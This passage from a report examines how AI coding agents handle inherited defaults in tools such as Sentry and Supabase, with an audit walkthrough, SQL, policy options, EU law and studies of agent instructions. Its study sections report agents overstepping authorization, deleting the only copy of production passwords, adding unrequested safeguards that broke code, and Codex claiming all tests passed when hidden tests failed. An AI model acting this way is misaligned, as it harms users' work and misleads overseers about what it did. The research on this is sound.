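### Human review of agents' changes

A reviewer might catch what an agent misses, but people appear to review agents' changes less often than other people's. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) examined pull requests that projects accepted in the summer of 2025. Among 2,232 from outside contributors, people reviewed 82.7% of those written by humans and 63.6% of those written by agents. After adjusting for the size of the change, the presence of tests and the project's popularity, they calculate that agent authorship lowered the odds of human review by 63.7%. To most readers, that figure will sound larger than the difference in review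 rates, which was 19 percentage points before adjustment.

The study includes only accepted pull requests, not those that reviewers rejected. Barrak and colleagues found that projects accepted infrastructure changes openly written by agents 8.4 percentage points less often than people's changes of the same type. The person who ran the agent may also have checked its work before submitting it, which would leave no record.

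Soualhi and Suleiman also studied agents' pull requests that changed both an application's code and its deployment files, which contain many of the settings discussed in this section. In one dataset, 43.1% of these pull requests were merged without any outside comment or review, compared with 56.2% in another. Half of the unreviewed pull requests were merged within about half an hour.

It is unclear whether changes to deployment files make reviewers more careful. In 687 matched pairs from the larger dataset, the review rate was 53.1% with such changes and 47.5% without. In 80 pairs from the smaller dataset, it was 36.2% with them and 52.5% without. The larger sample deserves more weight, but it lacks most of Claude Code's pull requests. Kraishan compared agents and found that Copilot's pull requests received the most reviews and requests for changes, while Claude Code's waited longest for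 a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours.

Reviewers and automated checks missed 60 of the 74 genuine passwords and keys that Sakib and colleagues found, even though all of them were visible in the added lines.

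## Whether agents should keep, override or report defaults

Reviewers who miss passwords written in the code are unlikely to notice a default that doesn't appear there. Someone has to check for it, and the agent is usually in the best position to do so because it knows what it installed and can read a manual in seconds. If the agent finds an unwanted default, it can keep it, override it or report it to the user.

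### An audit in five steps

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks an agent for a warning when an order fails and a page where customers can request a return and check on it later. The shop runs on Next.js and keeps its data in Supabase. The agent installs version 11 of Sentry's library with the one-line setup and creates a table called `returns`. It could then audit its own change:

1. List everything the change added.
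2. Work out the effective configuration.
3. Mark each setting that sends data or grants access.
4. Compare the marked settings with what the owner authorized.
5. Confirm the result by watching network traffic and testing access.

The list in step 1 comes from the code change and the lockfile, which records the exact version of every installed package. In this example, the list contains Sentry's library, the setup line and the SQL for the new table. It should also include any upgraded package, because an upgrade can change a default.

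Step 2 takes more care. Sentry's documentation lists what version 11 collects when nobody specifies anything, but other code in the project can override those values. According to Sentry, a component called `requestDataIntegration` can attach a category of data even when the main `dataCollection` option turns that category off. The agent therefore has to search the project for both names. For the table, it can query the database:

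```sql
select grantee, privilege_type
from information_schema.role_table_grants
where table_schema = 'public' and table_name = 'returns';

select relrowsecurity from pg_class
where oid = 'public.returns'::regclass;

select policyname, roles, cmd, qual, with_check
from pg_policies
where schemaname = 'public' and tablename = 'returns';
```

These queries show who has permission to use the table, whether Row Level Security (RLS) is on, and which policies exist. In a project with Supabase's older defaults, strangers and logged-in customers could both read and change everything, while in a newer project neither would have access. In both cases, the agent can correctly tell who has access without knowing which defaults apply.

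For a project with the older defaults, steps 3 and 4 might produce this table:

| Setting | Value in force | Does the request need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message and nearby lines of code | Sent to Sentry | Yes | Keep |
| Values the failing function was using | Sent, possibly with a customer's address | Often, because they show what went wrong | Ask the owner |
| Contents of submitted forms | Sent | No, though they may help explain a failure | Turn off and report |
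| Cookies and IP addresses | Sent | No | Turn off and report |
| Strangers' access to `returns` | Read and change every row | No | Remove |
| Customers' access to `returns` | Read and change every row | Only to add and read their own requests | Narrow |

To judge what the owner authorized, the agent can first check whether the warning or the returns page would still work without the setting. It can also look in the project for evidence of what the owner wants. For example, if the shop's privacy notice lists the companies that receive customer data and Sentry isn't among them, the owner probably hasn't agreed to send data to Sentry.

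In step 5, the agent can type an unusual phrase, such as `blue-heron-42`, into a form on a test copy of the shop, make the request fail, and search the outgoing traffic for the phrase. If the phrase appears, form contents are leaving the shop. Its absence is weaker evidence, because a different failure might send different fields. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from the security nonprofit OWASP, recommends a similar check with a network proxy to see what coding tools send.

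To test the table, the agent can create two customers with one return request each, then try to read, add, change and delete rows as a stranger and as each customer. The table must contain some rows, because an empty table returns nothing even if anyone can read it. Supabase (2026) warns that without a policy for reading, an update changes nothing and produces no error. The agent should therefore use administrator access afterward to check whether the row changed.

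The agent can turn off the unneeded data in Sentry with the options in the migration guide. However, Sentry's code for restoring the version 10 defaults still sends the failing function's values, because version 10 sent them too. The table needs these commands:

```sql
revoke all on public.returns from anon, authenticated;
grant select, insert on public.returns to authenticated;
alter table public.returns enable row level security;

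create policy "read own returns" on public.returns
  for select to authenticated using (auth.uid() = user_id);
create policy "add own returns" on public.returns
  for insert to authenticated with check (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

The first line matters in older projects because the grant, RLS and policies that Supabase recommends don't remove permissions the table has already inherited. RLS would still keep strangers out here because no policy gives them access, but a carelessly written policy added later could let them in.

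The agent can then report to the owner in a few sentences:

> Sentry will now record failed orders. By default, it would also have received what customers type, their cookies and their IP addresses, so I turned those off. Its reports can still contain a customer's address if the program was using the address when it failed. Should I remove that too? Removing it would make some failures harder to explain. Customers can see only their own return requests.

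### Keep the default

One argument for keeping a default is that agents should not make changes nobody requested. Nobody asked the agent to reconfigure Sentry, and a developer who later reads Sentry's manual will expect the documented behavior. Unrequested changes can also do damage. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy a folder that led three of four agents to delete the only copy of the project's production passwords.

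But keeping a default can also exceed the request. The agent created a table that strangers can edit, which the owner didn't ask for. If we judge restraint by the effects of a change, restricting access to the table is more restrained, even though it takes more code.

Keeping defaults also produces inconsistent results. An agent that keeps them would send Sentry the contents of customers' forms under version 11 but only their length under version 10. It would leave a new table open in an older Supabase project and closed in a newer one. The owner may want the same thing in all of these cases. The policy works well for settings that neither send data nor affect access, such as the number of reports per minute.

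### Override it silently

An owner who has never heard of RLS gains little from being asked about it. A competent agent should arguably protect the table without asking, just as an electrician grounds an outlet. The more restrictive setting often doesn't make the software any less useful. The returns page, for example, works just as well when strangers can't read the table.

Other overrides have drawbacks. If an agent turns off the collection of submitted form contents, the owner may be unable to tell why certain orders fail. The owner can turn collection back on after the first unexplained failure, but a rare failure might not happen again for months.

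An agent can also break a feature while trying to make it safer. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents small programming tasks with a 278-word file of rules. One rule told them to add idempotency keys, which stop a program from processing the same request twice. Another told them to do exactly what the task asked. The tasks didn't ask for keys, so the two rules conflicted. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests moved by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

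In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests had passed, but its code failed most of the hidden tests. The 11 steps came from only four projects, and each condition ran once, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. But it shows that an agent can add an unrequested safeguard, break the program for its users and not notice.

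An override may also do nothing because the agent invented the option. Supabase has seen agents invent commands, such as `supabase db execute`. An invented command fails with an error, so the agent can correct it, but an invented option in a JavaScript settings object usually produces no error, and a reviewer who sees it may believe the shop is protected. The agent can reduce this risk by copying the option's name from the documentation for the installed version, but only the traffic test shows whether the option works.

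An agent has little reason to leave an override unreported, even when the override is right. The owner can read one sentence about it in the agent's summary in a few seconds, and will then know where to look if something stops working.

### Report it and ask

The owner is often the only person who knows whether a setting is acceptable. Agents that stop to ask also exceed their authorization less often. Qu and colleagues gave agents harmless tasks that could lead them to do more than the user had authorized. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, running without such checks, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the agent software.

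The comparison probably overstates the benefit of asking. The benchmark counts violations whether or not the agent finishes the task, so an agent that stops early has fewer chances to commit one. The tasks also involved actions such as deleting files, not inherited defaults.

Frequent questions, such as OpenClaw's approval requests and websites' cookie notices, wear people out, and a person who wants to get back to work may approve anything. When an agent works alone overnight, nobody is there to answer.

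The agent can avoid much of this by reporting more changes than it asks about. In the shop example, it reports several changes but asks about only one setting, which involves a trade-off between privacy and useful information. It can save such questions for the end of the task and use the narrower value in the meantime. The interim value matters because many owners will never answer, and it will then become the new default.

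A report alone may not be enough, so the agent should also write the chosen value into the project's settings, where later reviewers and agents can find it. OWASP warns that reviewers who focus on the requested change often miss other edits, and advises them not to approve a change based on its description. An explicit safe setting may also serve as a good example for later agents. Sun and colleagues found that agents wrote more secure applications when the project already contained secure ones than when it contained none, although they didn't test settings.

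### Have the vendor change it

A vendor that changes a default can protect more people than any instruction to individual agents can, including people whose agents never run an audit. When Supabase stopped opening new tables automatically, the change covered tables made by any tool, including agents that had no information about the change.

But changing a default is slow and can break working software. Supabase scheduled its change over six months, with four emails to the owners of active projects. It also published instructions for anyone whose application broke after they adopted the new default early. Following them restores automatic access for future tables and gives strangers and customers access to every existing table in the standard part of the database, so the owner then has to close the private ones again. Someone rushing to fix a broken shop could easily forget that step and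 leave previously closed tables exposed.

Vendors don't always narrow their defaults, as Sentry's version 11 and the maintainers' case for opt-out telemetry show. A vendor's defaults reflect its own interests and those of all its customers, which may differ from the interests of a particular shop's customers.

An agent can't wait for a vendor in the middle of a task, so this policy can only supplement the others. But the agent can consider defaults when choosing between two similar libraries.

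### What should change the answer

Agents have good reason to treat defaults differently depending on whether the owner can undo the harm they cause. The owner can change almost any setting back in a minute, but that doesn't always undo the harm. Closing a table that was open for an hour is enough if it contained only test data, but it doesn't remove copies that a stranger has already made of real customers' addresses. The agent should therefore settle questions of access before real data arrives.

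It also matters whose data a default shares. An owner can reasonably decide whether a tool may report how often they use it, but they can't give away customers' privacy so freely. The same is true of an employee who uses an agent with an employer's confidential code. An agent should need a stronger reason to share other people's data than the user's failure to object.

Whether a default sends data or widens access matters less than it first appears, because either kind can be worse. Suppose a delivery address either goes to Sentry in an error report or sits in a table that strangers can read. Sentry is a known company with a contract and a reputation, whereas anyone might read the table. But Sentry certainly receives the report, and perhaps nobody ever finds the table.

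Defaults that share data and defaults that widen permissions differ in how to test for them and in the harm an override usually does. Blocking public access to a database table rarely harms a feature meant for customers, while cutting diagnostic data can make failures harder to explain. An agent can therefore close unneeded access more readily, provided it tests the feature afterward.

Together, these considerations suggest roughly the following:

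| Inherited default | What the agent does at first | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on reports per minute | Keeps it | Nothing |
| Counts of how often the owner uses a tool | Keeps it, unless the owner has opted out elsewhere | One sentence, with the off switch |
| Full text of the owner's commands | Turns it off | Asks if the owner wants to share them |
| Customers' form contents in error reports | Turns it off | Explains what the owner loses |
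| Customer records open to strangers | Closes them | One sentence |

The second row is the most debatable. Some owners object to any data collection without consent, and an agent should turn collection off if its owner is known to object. For other owners, the stakes are low enough that a clear notice seems sufficient.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Keeping a default that affects personal data may be unlawful. Article 25(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires controllers to process by default only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. A controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, in this case normally the shop's owner. The duty covers how much data the shop collects, what it does with the data, how long it stores the data and who can access it.

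The article also requires that, by default, personal data not become accessible "without the individual's intervention to an indefinite number of natural persons". A table of return requests that anyone can read would be hard to reconcile with this rule. The GDPR can also apply to shops outside the EU that sell to people there.

The owner can't shift this duty to the maker of a library. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 4/2019* on Article 25 that controllers should assess the risks of third-party software and switch off functions that have no legal basis or don't fit the intended purpose. For Sentry, somebody has to decide whether finding the cause of failed orders requires cookies, IP addresses and form contents. An agent can do most of the work of finding these functions, but the owner remains responsible.

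People can still disagree about what is "necessary." A shop might reasonably need a customer's postal code to explain failures that affect only certain addresses. It would be harder to justify collecting every form from every customer in case one proves useful.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation covering most hardware and software sold in the EU, requires manufacturers to ship products with a secure-by-default configuration, unless they and a business customer agree otherwise for a custom-made product. It also limits the data a product processes to what its intended purpose requires. Under its timetable, these requirements apply from December 11, 2027, and manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026.

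The act will not cover defaults in open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, or in many purely hosted services. Products already on the market before December 2027 will have to meet its requirements only if they change substantially. Most of the manufacturers' duties are still a year away, but the owner's duty under the GDPR already applies.

### What model developers tell their models

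In October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and attend to the people affected. In the shop example, those people include the customers, and anyone who has read the documentation can foresee that Sentry will receive their addresses.

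OpenAI dealt more directly with missing instructions in an earlier explanation of its approach, from March 2026. It expected agents to fill in details on their own "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI's general view of side effects has probably not changed much.

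Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to take high-stakes autonomous actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. This is a useful test for defaults, because the owner of the shop would surely have refused to let strangers edit return requests. The constitution also says that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time, so on long tasks it encourages Claude to find a way to ask a question, or to make its choices clear and reversible, and to keep working in the meantime.

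Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model should fail a task rather than work around a rule. If the owner had forbidden sending customer data to other companies, and the agent couldn't find a way to finish the crash warnings within that rule, an agent following the code would leave them unfinished. The draft is not yet used for training, and Microsoft plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

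All these principles support caution and reporting over accepting defaults unchecked. But a model can apply them only to defaults it has detected, and general advice about side effects doesn't specify where to look.

### Instructions written for agents

Security organizations and software vendors give more specific instructions. OWASP tells teams to flag unexpected changes to lockfiles and build settings, as well as any generated change that adds network access during building or publishing. It also recommends limiting which parts of the network an agent can reach. Most of these checks start from the files that changed, so they would flag the new Sentry package but not the data that Sentry collects by default.

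Supabase publishes a skill that tells agents to consult current documentation before writing code and to look up commands with `--help` instead of guessing. Its short security checklist covers at least one inherited default. In PostgreSQL, the database behind Supabase, a view is a saved query that works like a table. By default, it runs with its creator's permissions, so it can bypass row-level security (RLS) and show customers each other's orders. The checklist tells agents to add `security_invoker = true`, which makes the view respect the permissions of the person using it.

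Another part of the skill shows how hard such advice is to word. According to a passage reproduced by skills.sh, a directory of skills, new tables may not be available to an application automatically, and the roles `anon` and `authenticated` then need explicit access. But `anon` is the role for people who haven't logged in, and it should have no access to the shop's `returns` table. An agent that follows the passage literally would grant more access than the page needs and rely on RLS to block people who haven't logged in.

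Sentry's migration guide includes a prompt that users can paste into their agent, with instructions to download the guide, inspect the project and "preserve the intended data collection behavior". The agent is also supposed to summarize the changes and any remaining manual steps, which gives the user a chance to learn about the new defaults.

In many projects, though, developers inherited the old behavior without intending it. The guide tells those who relied on the version 10 defaults to write those values into their code. That avoids an unexpected change, but it may preserve a setting the owner never considered. The prompt also tells the agent to verify the upgrade with the project's existing checks, but few projects are likely to have a test for what Sentry receives.

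### Whether such instructions work

The most direct test of an inherited default is in Supabase's *Are Supabase docs agent-friendly?* (2026), where an agent had to set up access rules for a to-do app and a public weather dashboard. The request told the agent to read and follow Supabase's guide to row-level security (RLS), but didn't otherwise mention security. Afterward, people who hadn't logged in still had permission to add, change and delete rows in all six tables.

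Supabase describes this as agents granting access, but the permissions were probably inherited defaults, because the fix was to add steps to the guide that revoke all default grants. Once the guide included those steps with sample code, the check passed every day. The leftover permissions didn't necessarily expose the tables, since RLS could still have blocked changes. But the test shows that an agent can keep a dangerous default while following official instructions, and that a small change to those instructions can prevent this.

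The position of the instructions also mattered. Supabase added advice to the same guide on testing access, but agents wrote the tests only after Supabase moved the examples next to the code that a reader would copy. Both results come from one vendor's test of one guide, so they may not apply to other products.

Supabase also tested its skill in April 2026, on six tasks. A language model scored the results:

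| Agent | No tools or skill | Supabase's tools | Tools and skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 58% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 58% | 71% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 71% | 71% | 88% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 Mini | 42% | 63% | 71% |

Agents could search Supabase's documentation, but those without the skill never did. With the skill, every model set `security_invoker` correctly. The sample is too small to trust the exact differences, but this result supports Supabase's view that the models could use the setting but couldn't identify when it was needed.

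Newer models needed less help. In its July announcement of a larger benchmark, Supabase (2026) reports that Opus 5 and Kimi K3 completed all tasks in one category without the skill. The skill raised Sonnet 5 from 78% to 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 89% to 100%. However, Claude Code consulted the documentation in fewer than 40% of tasks even with skills loaded. A separate skill on good database practice originally loaded in only about one in ten sessions. Supabase raised this to 60% by rewriting the skill's description.

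Agents generally follow the instructions they read. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) studied files that tell agents how to work on a project. Agents used a package manager called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. The files didn't significantly improve the share of tasks completed, and they raised costs by about a fifth. The study didn't test security, but it suggests that agents are more likely to follow a concrete instruction, such as "list every new service that receives customer data", than general advice to be careful.

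When Sun and colleagues gave agents general warnings to be careful about security or about existing code, the agents copied fewer vulnerabilities but still copied some. Telling the agents to follow the project's existing style made the problem worse. Jha and colleagues conclude from their survey that generated code tends to be insecure unless developers state their security requirements.

Telling an agent the limits of its task can greatly reduce overstepping. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt explained what the user had authorized. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the explanation and in none with it. The shop owner could similarly write, "Don't send customer data to other companies or make anything public without asking." That should help when the agent can see that an action would break the instruction, but it may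 not help with a default the agent doesn't know about.

Instructions in ordinary language also don't block an action the way a built-in control does. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, identified 870 security rules in the instruction files of 481 public projects. Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce about 4% to 16% of them, depending on how closely a control had to match the rule. They can block the command `npm publish`, for instance, but a rule against logging customers' secrets requires the model to recognize a secret. The controls can also surprise people, because a list of allowed websites in Claude Code's sandbox blocks other sites only if the user turns on a second, stricter setting.

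A control that fits the rule can work when the model's judgment fails. Dhuri put a filter in front of a test service, and it blocked all 11 forbidden requests. These all came from one agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, and a scripting error prevented a fair comparison with the written rules alone. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that combining permission rules with purpose-built tools reduced agents' unwanted actions by up to 52% without making the agents worse at their tasks.

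For the shop, turning the last step of the audit into automatic tests is a better safeguard than a network filter. A filter could stop the shop's server from contacting any company the owner hasn't approved, but it wouldn't stop Sentry, once approved, from receiving too much data. One test would fail if `blue-heron-42` appeared in an error report, and another would fail if a stranger could read or change a return request. The project could run both tests after every upgrade, including upgrades an agent performs without reading the release notes.
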